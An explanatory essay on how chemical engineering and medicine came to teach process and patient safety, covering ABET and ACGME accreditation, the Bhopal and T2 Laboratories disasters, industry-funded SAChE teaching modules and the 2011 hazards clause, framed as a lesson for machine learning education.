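# How chemical engineering and medicine made safety part of their teaching, and what machine learning programs can take from it

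## How the content of a professional degree is decided

Chemical engineers design and run plants that hold large amounts of flammable, explosive or toxic material, and physicians give treatments that can injure patients. Yet for most of the twentieth century, a student could usually finish training in either profession without any structured teaching on how plants explode or how hospitals harm people. That began to change in chemical engineering after the Bhopal gas leak of 1984, which killed thousands of people around a pesticide plant in India, and in medicine after *To Err Is Human*, a 1999 US Institute of Medicine report on deaths from medical error. Over the following decades, both professions made safety part of the technical subject, taught alongside reactor design or diagnosis. What led them to do this, and could the same happen in machine learning, where safety means studying and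 preventing harmful, unreliable or unintended behavior in systems that learn from data?

In the United States, professors, not a government ministry, write the syllabus. Several other groups have some power to influence what they include.

### Process safety and patient safety

Process safety means preventing fires, explosions and toxic releases from chemical plants. Engineers distinguish it from personal safety, which protects workers from falls, cuts and acid splashes. A good personal safety record is weak evidence of process safety. A plant can go years without an injury because everyone holds the handrail and wears goggles, while a relief valve on one of its reactors is too small to vent the gas from a runaway reaction. Similarly, a university department with spotless laboratories and a strict goggles rule has taught personal safety, but its students may still not know how to spot the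 undersized valve.

Patient safety means preventing harm caused by health care rather than by disease, such as harm from a wrong drug or a missed handover (when one clinician passes responsibility for a patient to the next). Hospitals often run patient safety together with quality improvement, a broader activity in which a team measures how some part of care is working, changes it, and measures again. A project to stop nurses confusing two similar vials is both, but a project to shorten the wait for a routine scan is quality improvement that may have nothing to do with safety. A residency that reports many improvement projects has therefore not necessarily taught much about harm.

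### Three kinds of training

In the US a chemical engineer normally needs a four-year bachelor's degree. Students begin with mathematics, chemistry and physics, go on to fluid flow, heat transfer, thermodynamics and reactors, and finish with a capstone course in which they design a whole plant or system. ABET, the body that accredits engineering and computing degrees, sets the broad requirements. Its *Criteria for Accrediting Engineering Programs, 2025* requires an engineering degree to include at least 30 semester credit hours of mathematics and basic science, at least 45 of engineering topics, some broader education, and a major design project that applies engineering standards under multiple constraints. Departments choose the courses, so one that wants to teach process safety can create a separate course, spread the material through existing ones, or put it into the capstone. Graduates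 can start work at a plant straight away. Some later seek a state license as a professional engineer, but many who work in industry never need one.

Physicians train for much longer, and much of that training happens on the job. After four years of medical school, US graduates enter a residency, three or more years of supervised practice, mostly in hospitals. The Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME) accredits these programs, and its *Common Program Requirements (Residency)* (2026) cap residents' work at 80 hours a week, averaged over four weeks. ACGME also takes as a premise that habits of practice formed in residency "persist many years later". If so, the hospital where a doctor trains matters at least as much as the lectures.

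Machine learning has no standard educational path. A student may earn a degree with machine learning in its title, take a few electives within a computer science degree, or work through a sequence of online courses, and then go straight to building systems. None of these routes leads to a license. ABET accredits computing degrees, but its *Criteria for Accrediting Computing Programs, 2026* do not list machine learning among the topics of a computer science degree. The 40 required hours cover algorithms, theory, programming languages and software development, with some exposure to areas such as operating systems and networking. An accredited department could therefore graduate computer scientists who have never trained a model. Separate criteria for artificial intelligence degrees are close to adoption, with a final vote due on 6 November 2026, according to CSAB (2026), the society that leads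 on computing criteria within ABET.

### Seven ways a topic gets into a curriculum

| Mechanism | What happens | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Free teaching material | Someone outside the department writes lectures, problems or videos and gives them away | Companies, professional societies and charities, though each professor decides whether to use it |
| Accreditation | Outside reviewers check a program against set criteria | The accrediting body and the societies that draft its criteria |
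| Examinations | Graduates must pass a test to obtain a license or certificate | Licensing and specialty boards |
| Inspection of the training site | Visitors examine the workplace where trainees learn | The accrediting body, with the cooperation of the hospital |
| Employer demand | Firms prefer to hire people who know the subject | Employers |
| Prepared teachers | Faculty learn the subject well enough to teach it | Universities, through hiring, and whoever pays for workshops |
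| Student demand | Students choose a course, or press for one | Students |

ABET's *What Is Accreditation?* defines accreditation as a review process, renewed periodically, that determines whether educational programs meet defined standards of quality. In the US it is voluntary, and private nonprofit bodies carry it out. ABET has accredited 4,863 programs at 950 colleges and universities in 42 countries, according to its *Accreditation* page. It accredits programs individually, so a university can have ABET accreditation for chemical engineering but not for computer science.

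ABET's *Accreditation Policy and Procedure Manual (APPM), 2026-2027* (2026) sets out the steps of a review. The university has to request the review in writing. The department then writes a self-study that explains how it meets each criterion. A team of volunteers, typically a chair and one evaluator for each program, visits for about three days. The team interviews faculty and students, reads graded work that can include capstone projects, and looks for evidence that the department covers every topic on the list. An ABET commission votes on the result. A program with no serious faults has its next full review in six years.

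If a program does not meet a criterion, reviewers record a "deficiency". An accredited program typically gets about two years to fix it. Within 60 days of the final statement, the university must tell the program's students and faculty why ABET took the action and how the program plans to respond. ABET does not grant a second period to fix the same deficiency, so a department that ignores the problem can expect to lose its accreditation and would then have to remove claims of accreditation from its publications.

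How serious that threat is depends on what students and graduates need accreditation for. The Liaison Committee on Medical Education (LCME) accredits US programs that lead to the MD degree, against 12 standards. According to LCME's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, students at accredited schools can sit the national licensing examination, their graduates can enter ACGME-accredited residencies, and most state licensing boards require an accredited school. An American MD school without accreditation would have great trouble producing practicing doctors, so accreditation is voluntary in little more than the legal sense. An unaccredited chemical engineering department would suffer in reputation and its graduates might find licensing harder, but chemical companies could still hire them. A machine learning program that declined accreditation would currently lose very little.

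ABET has general criteria, which every engineering program must meet, and program criteria, which apply to a single discipline. Under the general criteria, graduates must be able to design solutions "with consideration of public health, safety, and welfare". That wording covers bridges as well as reactors, and a chemical engineering department could satisfy it without teaching anything about explosions. The program criteria for chemical engineering require the curriculum to include the design, analysis and control of processes, "including the hazards associated with these processes". That phrase is the only discipline-specific rule on hazards. The criteria set no minimum number of hours and don't require any faculty member to have worked in a plant, though a general rule requires faculty to be competent to cover the curriculum. Construction engineering programs, by contrast, must have at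 least one faculty member with full-time industry experience and decision-making responsibility.

Under ABET's procedures, a discipline's professional society proposes the text of such requirements, which the accreditor's staff do not normally draft. For chemical engineering, the lead society is the American Institute of Chemical Engineers. A criteria committee and then the relevant commission consider the proposal, the public gets at least 180 days to comment on any substantive change, and a separate body of delegates gives final approval. People who want a safety requirement in their field therefore have to persuade its professional society first. Because full reviews come every six years, the last department may face a new rule about five years after the first.

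Program criteria apply to a degree according to its title, so a degree with "chemical" in its title has to meet the chemical engineering criteria. A department that dislikes a set of criteria can, in principle, avoid them by teaching much the same material under a different title. This would be odd in chemical engineering but fairly easy in computing, where degree titles vary a great deal.

Board examinations influence what residency programs teach. ACGME, which accredits the programs, looks at the share of each program's graduates who pass their specialty board's examination at the first attempt. For an annual written exam, a program's pass rate over three years must either be higher than that of the bottom five percent of programs in its specialty or reach 80 percent. Residency directors therefore have good reason to teach whatever the board tests. If the board adds questions on patient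 safety, directors have a reason to teach it even if ACGME does not change its own rules.

Medical accreditors inspect hospitals because residents learn there. According to ACGME, its Clinical Learning Environment Review (CLER) program sent visitors to teaching hospitals between 2012 and 2025 to see how far residency training engaged with patient safety and the quality of care. The visitors met executives, residents and faculty, walked the patient floors and, according to ACGME's *CLER Site Visit* page, told the hospital's leaders at the end what they had seen. Engineering has no close equivalent. ABET's reviewers check that university facilities are adequate and safe for teaching, but they do not visit the plants where graduates will work.

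Employers can influence a degree's content both formally and informally. ABET requires each program to base its educational objectives on the needs of its "constituencies", which can include employers, and to have enough faculty for regular contact with practitioners and employers of students. Companies may or may not use this influence to ask for process safety. If recruiters never ask about it in interviews, students are likely to conclude that employers don't value it.

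Medical students have a say in their education through accreditation. According to the LCME, students carry out their own analysis of their school before each full accreditation visit, which comes every eight years, and also sit on the committee as voting members. In other fields, students influence what is taught mostly through enrollment, since electives tend to survive only if students sign up for them.

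Unlike the mechanisms above, free material and training for teachers put no pressure on anyone. They make teaching safety easier for a professor who already wants to do it. A professor of reaction kinetics may have spent a whole career in research and never seen a hazard review, and a good set of worked problems, or a week at a plant, can solve that. Neither will persuade a colleague who thinks the syllabus is full. An accreditor can get that colleague to teach safety, but without decent material or training, the likely result is a single lecture given only to meet the requirement. The mechanisms probably work best in combination, and the order in which they arrive may matter too.

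### Adoption and effect

Success can mean adoption, where programs teach the topic, or effect, where practitioners then act differently. People can easily mistake adoption for effect, because adoption is much easier to observe and because members of a profession that has changed its rules will want to believe that it has also changed its practice.

It is hard to establish even how widely departments have adopted process safety teaching. ABET publishes which programs are accredited but keeps its correspondence with universities confidential, so an outsider cannot count how many departments have had trouble with the hazards requirement. A department that says it "teaches process safety" may mean a required course or forty minutes in the final year.

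The form of a requirement makes some difference here. ABET's line on hazards concerns what the curriculum includes, so a reviewer looks for coverage. ACGME frames much of its safety material as competencies, meaning things a trainee must be able to do. Residents "must demonstrate competence in participating in identifying system errors", must know how to report a safety event, and must take part in real or simulated safety or improvement work such as a root cause analysis, a structured search for why something went wrong. This puts the rule somewhat closer to behavior, though a program can still treat a simulated exercise as a box to tick. (ACGME's *Common Program Requirements (Residency) Tracked Changes Copy* (2026) is a proposed revision from September 2026, so the wording may change.)

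For effect, researchers in medical education and industrial training often use the Kirkpatrick levels, a scale that Donald Kirkpatrick, an American specialist in workplace training, introduced in 1959. Suppose a hospital gives its new residents a two-hour session on handovers. The four levels would look like this:

1. Reaction: the residents rate the session as useful on a feedback form.
2. Learning: in a simulated handover the next day, they mention drug allergies and pending test results more often than they did before.
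3. Behavior: three months later, an observer on the ward hears them do the same with real patients at the end of a long shift.
4. Results: fewer patients come to harm because the night doctor did not know something that the day doctor knew.

Success at one level does not guarantee success at the next. Residents can enjoy a session and learn nothing from it, or learn a good handover routine and drop it within a week because the senior doctor on the ward finds it slow. The evidence also gets harder to collect further down the list. A feedback form takes little effort, while a study of patient harm needs records from many wards over many months and a way to rule out other causes, such as new software or an extra night nurse added the same year.

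This problem is worse in chemical engineering. Hospitals harm patients often enough that a large study might detect a change. Major explosions are rare, and the graduates of any one department scatter across dozens of companies, where most of them will never be near one. A department could teach process safety very well for thirty years without a detectable effect on accident statistics. We can therefore conclude little from a lack of level 4 evidence in chemical engineering. It is usually more useful to ask whether anyone has looked at level 3, which covers whether engineers who had the teaching run better hazard reviews or speak up more readily about an undersized valve.

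## Industry-supplied teaching material in chemical engineering after Bhopal

In chemical engineering, free teaching material on hazards was available years before any accreditation rule covered them. Chemical companies paid for much of it, and they began after the disaster at Bhopal, at a plant that one of them partly owned.

### Bhopal and the companies' response

The plant in Bhopal made pesticides and stored methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic liquid, in large tanks. Union Carbide India Limited, a subsidiary that the American company Union Carbide owned jointly with Indian investors, ran the plant. On the night of 2 December 1984, water got into one of the tanks. Methyl isocyanate reacts with water and gives off heat, which speeds up the reaction and produces still more heat. Pressure rose until gas escaped through a vent and drifted over crowded neighborhoods where most people were asleep.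 The operator had shut down the refrigeration unit meant to keep the liquid cold, and the flare that should have burned escaping gas was out of service. Peterson (2008), in *Bhopal Plant Disaster*, a case study for teaching engineering ethics, puts the leak at about 40 tons.

There is no agreed count of the victims. The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS, 2026), which grew out of the disaster, gives more than 3,000 deaths and over 100,000 injuries. *The World's Worst Industrial Disaster*, a classroom exercise for chemistry students by Lamichhane, Ratcliff and colleagues, gives almost 20,000 deaths. AIChE's *The Bhopal Gas Tragedy* gives almost 500,000 injuries. Some of the gap probably depends on whether a count includes people who died of their injuries after the first days.

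Chemical engineers worried about explosions long before 1984. Hendershot's *History of Process Safety and Loss Prevention* traces American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) meetings on ammonia plant safety back to the 1950s, but these meetings served specialists. In AIChE's *Center for Chemical Process Safety Marks 30 Years* (2015), Scott Berger, a former director of the center, recalls that before the 1980s companies thought of safety mainly as preventing personal injuries and practiced process safety inconsistently.

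In February 1985, leaders of several chemical companies asked the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) for a major effort to improve process safety. AIChE's council approved the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS) on 23 March, less than four months after the Bhopal gas leak. The center started with 39 member companies and now has nearly 300. Improving undergraduate teaching was one of its charter activities, according to a lecture notice on Inside OSU, an Oklahoma State University site.

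Companies had practical reasons to pay for university teaching. AIChE's *SAChE Celebrates 30 Years of Advancing Safety Education* reports that, in the years before 2016, CCPS board members complained that new hires knew too little about process safety and that most professors had never worked in a plant. Louvar, writing as a consultant to CCPS in *Safety and Chemical Engineering Education*, argued that students should learn about safety in small amounts throughout the degree, until it became part of how they think, and that companies would teach them the detail later.

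Companies also had a reason to pay jointly. A company that pays to train a university's students cannot stop them from going to work for a competitor, so each company would rather let the others pay. A membership body partly solves this problem by splitting the cost among its members. After Bhopal, companies probably also feared that another catastrophe at any one plant would lead to public anger and new laws affecting all of them.

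### From homework problems to online courses

CCPS started with homework, publishing a book of 90 problems on safety, health and loss prevention in 1990 for use in existing courses such as thermodynamics, heat transfer and process control. *The 2023 Timepoint in the Development of Process Safety Education* (Ford, Dahm et al., 2025) reports that students and faculty got free copies. The format suited departments with no room for another course. A professor who normally asks how fast water drains from a tank could instead ask how fast a toxic liquid leaks through a hole in the tank, and students would practice the same equation.

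Around the same time, Daniel Crowl, a professor, and Joseph Louvar, then at the chemical company BASF, published *Chemical Process Safety: Fundamentals with Applications*. Crowl had come to the subject through a summer in a chemical plant in 1985. Industry already had plenty of reference books, but according to Ford and colleagues, there was nothing suitable for undergraduates. The textbook is now in its fourth edition. Of 38 departments that taught a required process safety course from a textbook in 2023, 89 percent used Crowl and Louvar.

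The Safety and Chemical Engineering Education program (SAChE) followed in 1992. CCPS ran it with universities, and membership grew from 37 institutions to more than 100. Its committee consisted of academics, industry representatives and staff from AIChE and CCPS (Spicer, Willey and colleagues, 2013, *The safety and chemical engineering education committee*). Over the years it produced 70 modules of lecture slides, videos, accident histories and worked problems, which member institutions received by mail or downloaded.

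Sources disagree on when SAChE began. Spicer and colleagues and AIChE date it to 1992, but Louvar dates it to 1985, as did Berger in remarks reported by the trade magazine ISHN. The most likely explanation is that Louvar and Berger counted from the founding of CCPS, whose aims included teaching from the start, and that the program got its name and member universities in 1992.

By 2008 SAChE also offered certificates to students who studied particular modules and passed a test. Louvar advised students to list the certificates on their résumés, saying recruiters valued them. That may well be true, but he was promoting the program and gave no hiring figures.

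In 2016 AIChE overhauled the program. Only a few hundred students a year were taking SAChE courses at that point, although this figure probably leaves out students whose professors had put SAChE slides into a lecture. Chevron provided the first money for the overhaul, and Dow was among the companies that supported the launch. The modules became interactive online courses at three levels, free to students and professors. By January 2022, students had earned more than 216,000 certificates and 765 universities were taking part. One student can earn many certificates, so there were fewer students than certificates. Usage in 2025 was "steady compared to previous years", according to CCPS.

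### One module, in five courses

A module on the 1976 accident at Seveso, in northern Italy, shows how SAChE material fits into an ordinary course. A reactor released a small quantity of dioxin, a very toxic by-product, over the surrounding area. The usual explanation is that workers stopped the batch and the stirrer for the weekend while the metal wall above the liquid was still hot. The wall heated the top layer of the unstirred liquid, starting a slow decomposition reaction that went out of control some hours later.

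The Seveso package takes about 50 minutes, or one lecture, to present, according to AIChE's *Design*, a catalogue of modules. It includes five problems with solutions, one each for courses in stoichiometry (how much product a reaction yields), thermodynamics, kinetics (how fast a reaction goes), heat transfer and ethics. The catalogue lists Ronald Willey, a professor at Northeastern University, as the sponsor, usually the person who prepared the module.

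The accident suits these courses because students can analyze it with equations they are already learning, so professors can teach it without cutting other material. In heat transfer, a professor can ask how much heat flows from a hot wall into unstirred liquid. In thermodynamics, a professor can ask how much the mixture's temperature rises if none of the reaction's heat escapes. The rise equals the heat released per kilogram divided by the specific heat. With made-up but plausible numbers, a reaction that releases 400 kilojoules per kilogram in a mixture with a specific heat of 2 kilojoules per kilogram per degree would raise the temperature by 200 °C. Students would then see that a reactor running without trouble at 150 °C could reach 350 °C, where other reactions may start.

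Today's online courses work differently. AIChE's *Reactor Runaway and Overpressure Protection* lasts three and a half hours and is for students who have already studied reactor kinetics. It covers past accidents, how laboratories measure the heat of a reaction, ways to prevent a runaway, and the design of relief systems. A professor can assign all of it as homework without knowing much about relief valves. But the course is then separate from the kinetics syllabus, and the professor may never refer to it in class. One respondent to the 2023 survey complained that safety sometimes seems "just 'added' rather than fully integrated into courses".

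### Uptake

In a 2023 survey, Ford and colleagues asked chemical engineering departments in the US and Canada how many of the 36 SAChE courses then available each department required.

| SAChE courses required | Share of departments |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| 1 to 5 | 34% |
| 6 to 15 | 20% |
| 16 or more | 9% |

Thirty years after the program began, 71 percent of departments required five or fewer of its courses, even though the courses were free. The survey probably overstates how much departments require, because it was voluntary, committee members emailed people they knew to ask for replies, and more than half of the respondents taught process safety themselves. Departments uninterested in the subject are less likely to answer. The survey team also had ties to the material, since Crowl was a member and another member worked for AIChE.

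Required courses are a narrow measure, however. In the same survey, 63 percent of departments with a dedicated process safety course used SAChE material in it. The material was also designed to be used in small amounts across many courses. A 2010 survey found that 74 percent of responding departments covered safety and runaway reactions in their kinetics courses. Accreditors did not yet require any teaching on process hazards, so professors were already choosing to teach the subject in the course where it fits best. The homework book, the textbook and the modules may deserve some of the credit, but no one can say how much, because earlier surveys hardly asked about process safety.

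Other courses in the degree used the material less. In 2021, only 7 percent of courses on material and energy balances, usually the first core course in the subject, used a SAChE module. In a separate 2006 survey, 21 percent of 102 departments required a process safety course. That share has since more than doubled, but much of the growth came around or after the 2011 accreditation rule.

It is less clear what students learned from the modules. Ford, Aurand and colleagues (2024) went back to the survey data and found that departments requiring SAChE modules were more likely to expect a high level of understanding from their students. This doesn't show that the modules improved understanding, because professors' expectations don't measure what students know. Departments that care about process safety would also be likely to do both, assigning the modules and setting high expectations.

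### The 1992 federal rule and employer demand

Regulation might have achieved what free material did not, by making employers look for graduates who knew the subject. In 1992, the year SAChE began, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued its process safety management rule for plants that hold large quantities of certain dangerous chemicals. Employers must document how their process works and what its safety equipment can handle. A team must search the process for hazards and repeat the search at least every five years. Employers must also review changes to equipment before making them, and investigate serious incidents.

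These requirements created work for engineers who understood process safety, but the rule did not oblige companies to hire graduates who had studied it. A company could comply by training its own staff or paying consultants. The hazard review team must also include an employee with experience of that particular process, which a new graduate does not have. The rule probably did not make recruiters much more demanding, since CCPS board members were still complaining more than twenty years later that new hires lacked process safety knowledge, and their companies were presumably hiring those graduates anyway.

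The rule had a clearer effect on what the modules contained. One package in the catalogue supplies software for sizing relief valves, built around OSHA's requirement that plants keep their relief calculations on file. Another covers Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform that burned in 1988, killing 167 people. AIChE claims in its description that properly applying OSHA's rule could have eliminated every problem identified on the platform. Students who take these modules learn that the rule exists and what it is for, but they are less likely to learn that people disagree about whether it goes far enough.

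### Lessons paid for by the companies that have the accidents

Companies whose own plants could have a disaster help decide what students learn about past ones. CCPS's member companies choose its projects through a committee on which each has at least one representative, and only their employees can volunteer to work on a project. The governing board for 2025 included people from BP, Shell, ExxonMobil, BASF and Dow. Most of the planning board also came from companies. Neither board's membership list shows anyone affiliated with a regulator, a trade union or a community near a plant.

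The SAChE committee was more mixed. Professors prepared many of the modules, and a retired staff member of the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, co-sponsored one. But engineers from Dow, DuPont and Rohm and Haas also sponsored modules, and Dow, which bought Union Carbide in 2001, later helped to pay for the program's relaunch.

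The module on Bhopal, which Willey also prepared, is the most awkward case. AIChE recommends it for courses on process safety, kinetics or gas dispersion. It includes "Unraveling Bhopal", a 16-minute film that Union Carbide produced about its own investigation. The cause of the disaster is still in dispute. One theory is that a disgruntled employee deliberately connected a water hose to the tank. According to IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers based in Britain, this theory came from a report that Union Carbide commissioned. The main rival theory is that water ran in from elsewhere in the plant while workers were washing out a filter, but its critics point to closed valves and low water pressure. Union Carbide would have much less to answer for if the cause was sabotage rather than a badly run washing job, so a professor who shows only the film teaches the account of the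 company with the most at stake.

*Bhopal Plant Disaster* (2009), the revised version of Peterson's case study, covers much of what the module's description leaves out. It has appendices on the company, the economic climate in India, the legal and regulatory system, and how far the engineers and scientists were responsible. A class that used both the module and the case study would learn about the chemistry and about responsibility for the deaths, though chemical engineering professors are probably more comfortable teaching the chemistry.

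The Seveso module has a milder version of the same problem. AIChE lists the root causes as poor engineering design, operator negligence and poor supervision, and says the module aims to make engineers and supervisors "pay attention to the details". That is good advice for a young engineer, but the list attributes the accident to designers, operators and supervisors, and a student might never ask what the owners knew about the reaction or what happened to the families who had to leave their homes. A SAChE set of eight short accident histories does include poor management among the root causes.

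### The comparison with drug companies

Medicine has much more experience with this kind of conflict, because drug companies have long paid for doctors' continuing education. In a well-known 1992 study, James Orlowski and Leon Wateska tracked a hospital's use of two drugs before and after the makers flew some of its doctors to expenses-paid symposia at holiday resorts. Use of both drugs rose substantially, although most of the doctors had said beforehand that the trips would not influence them. A 2000 review by Ashley Wazana also linked attending company-sponsored teaching to more prescribing of the sponsor's drugs. Most of the studies he reviewed were observational, so some of the doctors may already have favored the drug.

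These findings and several marketing scandals contributed to new rules. The body that accredits continuing medical education in the US bars drug and device companies from controlling the content of accredited courses and requires organizers to disclose financial ties. Since 2010, federal law has required companies to report their payments to physicians so they can be made public. Many medical schools have gone further and restricted gifts and sales visits.

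The comparison fits SAChE only partly. A drug company profits when a doctor prescribes its drug, even if a cheaper one would work as well. A chemical company has little to gain from teaching students something false about runaway reactions, because it may employ those students and its own reactor could explode. On technical matters, the sponsor, the student and the plant's neighbors mostly want the same thing. Their interests diverge over blame, compensation and how strictly the government should regulate, so any bias is likely to take the form of omitted subjects rather than wrong equations. There seems to be no study of SAChE like the ones on prescribing, and one would be hard to run because nobody keeps a record of engineers' opinions to compare before and after.

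A few items in the catalogue resemble drug marketing. One gives universities access to SuperChems, commercial software for designing relief systems. The item's sponsor works for ioMosaic, which sells the software, and the description praises it much as a brochure would. Students who learn on one package may well ask for it when they start work, and software companies that give universities free licenses surely know this.

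SAChE meets medicine's requirement to disclose industry involvement but does not keep companies away from the content, as medicine also requires. AIChE names the sponsor of each module and usually the sponsor's employer, so a professor can see where the material comes from. It could hardly exclude companies from the content without losing most of what makes the material useful.

The main argument in the companies' defense is that many professors have never worked in a plant and need industry's help to teach safety. Several respondents to the 2023 survey said they relied on guest speakers from industry. BASF let Crowl film a video series on real process equipment at its site in Wyandotte, Michigan. Methods that companies developed for their own use, such as Dow's index for ranking fire and explosion hazards, also became teaching tools, and it is hard to see who else could have supplied the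 material for these.

The argument is weaker for accident histories. In 2023 the most widely used material in required process safety courses was the CSB's videos, which 89 percent of departments used, compared with 63 percent for SAChE. Universities can also build their own modules. The University of Michigan's *Monsanto Runaway Reaction* (2021) ties a 1969 reactor explosion in Illinois to a worked example in a standard reaction engineering textbook. Companies do hold much unpublished information. CCPS has a database of more than 875 incidents contributed by its members, but describes it as available to "most member companies" and does not mention universities. One professor in the survey complained of industry's "reluctance" to share meaningful examples. Another said the biggest difficulty was finding real piping diagrams for students to practice hazard reviews on.

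## The T2 Laboratories explosion and the 2011 accreditation rule

Free teaching material on hazards was optional, and many professors ignored it. In October 2011 ABET made teaching about hazards a condition of accreditation for chemical engineering degrees. The change began with an explosion four years earlier at T2 Laboratories, a small plant in Florida. One of the dead was a chemical engineer who had not understood how dangerous his own process was.

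### The accident of 19 December 2007

T2 Laboratories was a company in Jacksonville with 12 employees. A chemical engineer and a chemist founded it in 1996 to blend solvents, and in 2004 they began making MCMT, a gasoline additive that raises octane. According to the Chemical Safety Board's *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009), neither owner had worked with reactive processes before. The chemist took the recipe from old patents and ran about 110 trial batches in a one-liter reactor. Money was short, so the company built its plant around a secondhand 2,450-gallon reactor from 1962.

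The accident happened in the first of three production steps. An operator heated a hydrocarbon, a solvent called diglyme and blocks of sodium metal until the sodium melted and began to react with the hydrocarbon, giving off hydrogen and heat. At about 300°F the reaction produced enough heat to keep the temperature rising, so the operator turned the heating off. At about 360°F he started the cooling system, which sent city water into a jacket around the reactor, where it boiled and carried heat away as steam.

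On the day of the explosion, the temperature of the 175th batch kept climbing past the point where cooling should have held it. At 1:23 pm the operator had a colleague phone the owners, who were off site, to report a cooling problem. Without enough cooling the reaction ran away, and above about 390°F a second reaction began between the sodium and the solvent. In laboratory tests of the same recipe, this second reaction heated the mixture at 2,340°F per minute and burst the test cells. At 1:33 pm the reactor burst and its contents exploded with the force of about 1,400 pounds of TNT.

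The blast killed four people: the owner who was a chemical engineer, the operator with him in the control room, and two workers who were leaving the reactor area. It injured 32 others, 28 of whom worked for other businesses. Minutes earlier, the owner had told an employee he expected a fire, waved people away, and gone back to the control room, 50 feet from the reactor.

The Board never established which part of the cooling system failed. Many single faults, such as a stuck valve or a blocked pipe, could have stopped the water, and the operator had no backup supply. T2 did no preventive maintenance and ran parts of the system until they broke.

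The reactor's last safeguard was a rupture disk, a plate that bursts at a set pressure and lets the contents out through a vent pipe. T2 had chosen 400 psig (pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure), and employees said that the owner had sized the disk for the hydrogen that a normal batch produces. The Board concluded that once the second reaction had started, probably no disk of any size set at 400 psig could have saved the reactor. The same four-inch disk set at 75 psig would probably have been enough. Liquids boil at a lower temperature when the pressure is lower, so with the vent open at 75 psig the hydrocarbon and solvent would have boiled off during the first reaction. The vapor would have carried away heat and reactants, and the mixture would probably never have become hot enough for the second reaction.

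T2 had warnings in 2004, when three of its first ten batches overheated unexpectedly and one became a runaway reaction. The company adjusted the recipe between batches but never repeated one to find the cause. After the eleventh batch, the owner wrote to investors announcing a successful startup. In 2005 T2 made the batches a third larger, and the Board found no record of a new hazard analysis.

The trial batches had been misleading too. The chemist never took the small reactor above 380°F, ten degrees below the temperature at which the second reaction starts. The small reactor also needed no cooling, but that is little evidence that a large one wouldn't. A reactor loses heat through its walls, and a 2,450-gallon vessel has only about a twentieth as much wall area per liter of contents as a one-liter vessel of the same shape. Any chemical engineering student who has taken heat transfer can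 do that calculation. T2's engineers had presumably all taken the course, but they seem never to have asked what would happen if the reactor couldn't get rid of its heat.

### How the Board traced it to education

The Board gave a single root cause, that T2 did not recognize the runaway hazard of its own process, and then asked why. The owner had a bachelor's degree in chemical engineering and was active on his university's curriculum advisory board. The plant manager was also a chemical engineer, and T2 hired two more in 2006 to run the process. So at least four people with that training worked on the reactor, and none of them saw the need to test for a runaway.

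The Board concluded that chemical engineering education was part of the problem. Reactive hazards were not a basic part of the curriculum, and ABET did not require accredited programs to teach them, so T2's owners were poorly prepared to recognize the danger. Free guidance was already available, including two SAChE products on runaway reactions and a reference book on reactive hazards that AIChE's safety center had put online, but people who don't know a hazard exists are unlikely to look for guidance on it.

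Education is only part of the explanation, though. One of T2's design consultants told the company that it needed a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a structured search for ways a process can go wrong, but the Board found no evidence that T2 did one. The owners may not have understood why the study mattered, or may not have wanted to pay for it.

The federal process safety rule of 1992 did not cover the first step at T2, because OSHA's tests found that the mixture did not meet the agency's definition of a flammable liquid. The Board had already identified this gap in regulation in a 2002 study of 167 serious accidents with reactive chemicals, which had killed 108 people. More than half of the accidents involved chemicals outside the federal rules. The Board had asked OSHA and the Environmental Protection Agency to widen their coverage, but by 2009 neither had fully done so. It made no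 new recommendation to either agency after T2. It gave no reason, but it may have judged that professors would be easier to persuade than regulators.

The best argument for teaching safety in the degree is that many reactive accidents happen at small sites. A large chemical company can train new engineers itself and has specialists to check their work, but at a company of 12 people, the owner's degree may be all the safety training anyone has. However, a new curriculum reaches only new graduates, and it would have come far too late for T2's founders.

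### Three recommendations and no power to enforce them

The Board recommended that AIChE and ABET work together to add "reactive hazard awareness" to the requirements for bachelor's degrees in chemical engineering. Neither organization could make that change alone. The Board also recommended that AIChE tell all its student members about SAChE's certificate program, which had issued about 800 certificates in its first year.

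The Board cannot issue fines or orders, so a company can leave its recommendations unanswered. In 2021, an explosion at a resin plant in Columbus, Ohio, killed one worker. According to Processing Magazine's *CSB renews call for safety action after fatal Ohio resin plant explosion*, the Board sent the owner, Yenkin-Majestic, five recommendations in 2023 and has had no substantive reply. In September 2026, the company pleaded guilty to federal criminal charges over the explosion, but it still did not respond to the Board's next letter.

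AIChE was much more willing. Its member companies already wanted better-prepared graduates, and the change required very little of AIChE because university departments would do the teaching. Once ABET had adopted the change, departments had to comply to keep their accreditation, a requirement the Board could not have imposed itself.

### Seven words on hazards

AIChE's Education and Accreditation Committee worked with ABET on the new text, according to Harding, Harding and Montagna, in *What should every graduating chemical engineer know about process safety* (2015). The criteria already required students to apply science to the design, analysis and control of processes, and the committee added "including the hazards associated with these processes" to the end. ABET approved the addition in October 2011, a little over two years after the Board's report, and it took effect in 2012. Harding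 and colleagues date the change to 2010, but the Board and *Process Safety in the Classroom* (2014), a paper from an AIChE meeting, both give 2011.

The Chemical Safety Board had asked for awareness of reactive hazards, but ABET's wording covers every kind of process hazard, including toxic releases, fires and bursting tanks. In the Board's *CSB Applauds AIChE's Response to Including Reactive Hazard Awareness* (2012), its chairman, Rafael Moure-Eraso, called AIChE's response outstanding and said it had gone beyond what the Board envisioned. The Board also claimed that the new criteria would "require proficiency" in process hazards across a broad range of engineering disciplines. This overstated the clause, which requires only coverage, and only in chemical engineering and closely related degrees.

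A drawback of the broader wording is that a department could satisfy the clause with lectures on toxic gas clouds and flammable vapors and never mention runaway reactions, the one hazard the Board had specifically asked for. The risk varies by department, because ABET's *Criteria for Accrediting Engineering Programs* (2025) require "adequate content" in each area but do not prescribe courses. In February 2010, SAChE published a list of eight things that graduates should know, including how to characterize the hazards of chemicals and use at least one method of identifying hazards. Harding and colleagues recommend the list as a guide to meeting the clause, but ABET does not enforce it.

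The chemical engineering program at the University of California, Davis, has used this freedom to gradually expand its teaching of process safety. Jason White, who leads the program's accreditation work, describes the expansion in *Establishing Process Safety Culture in the Chemical Engineering Curriculum* (2026). After the 2011 change, most of the material was in one required fourth-year design course. Now it is in three required courses. First-year students write an essay on an accident of their choice, and in a fourth-year course three of the 17 lectures cover process safety. Students must also complete several SAChE modules.

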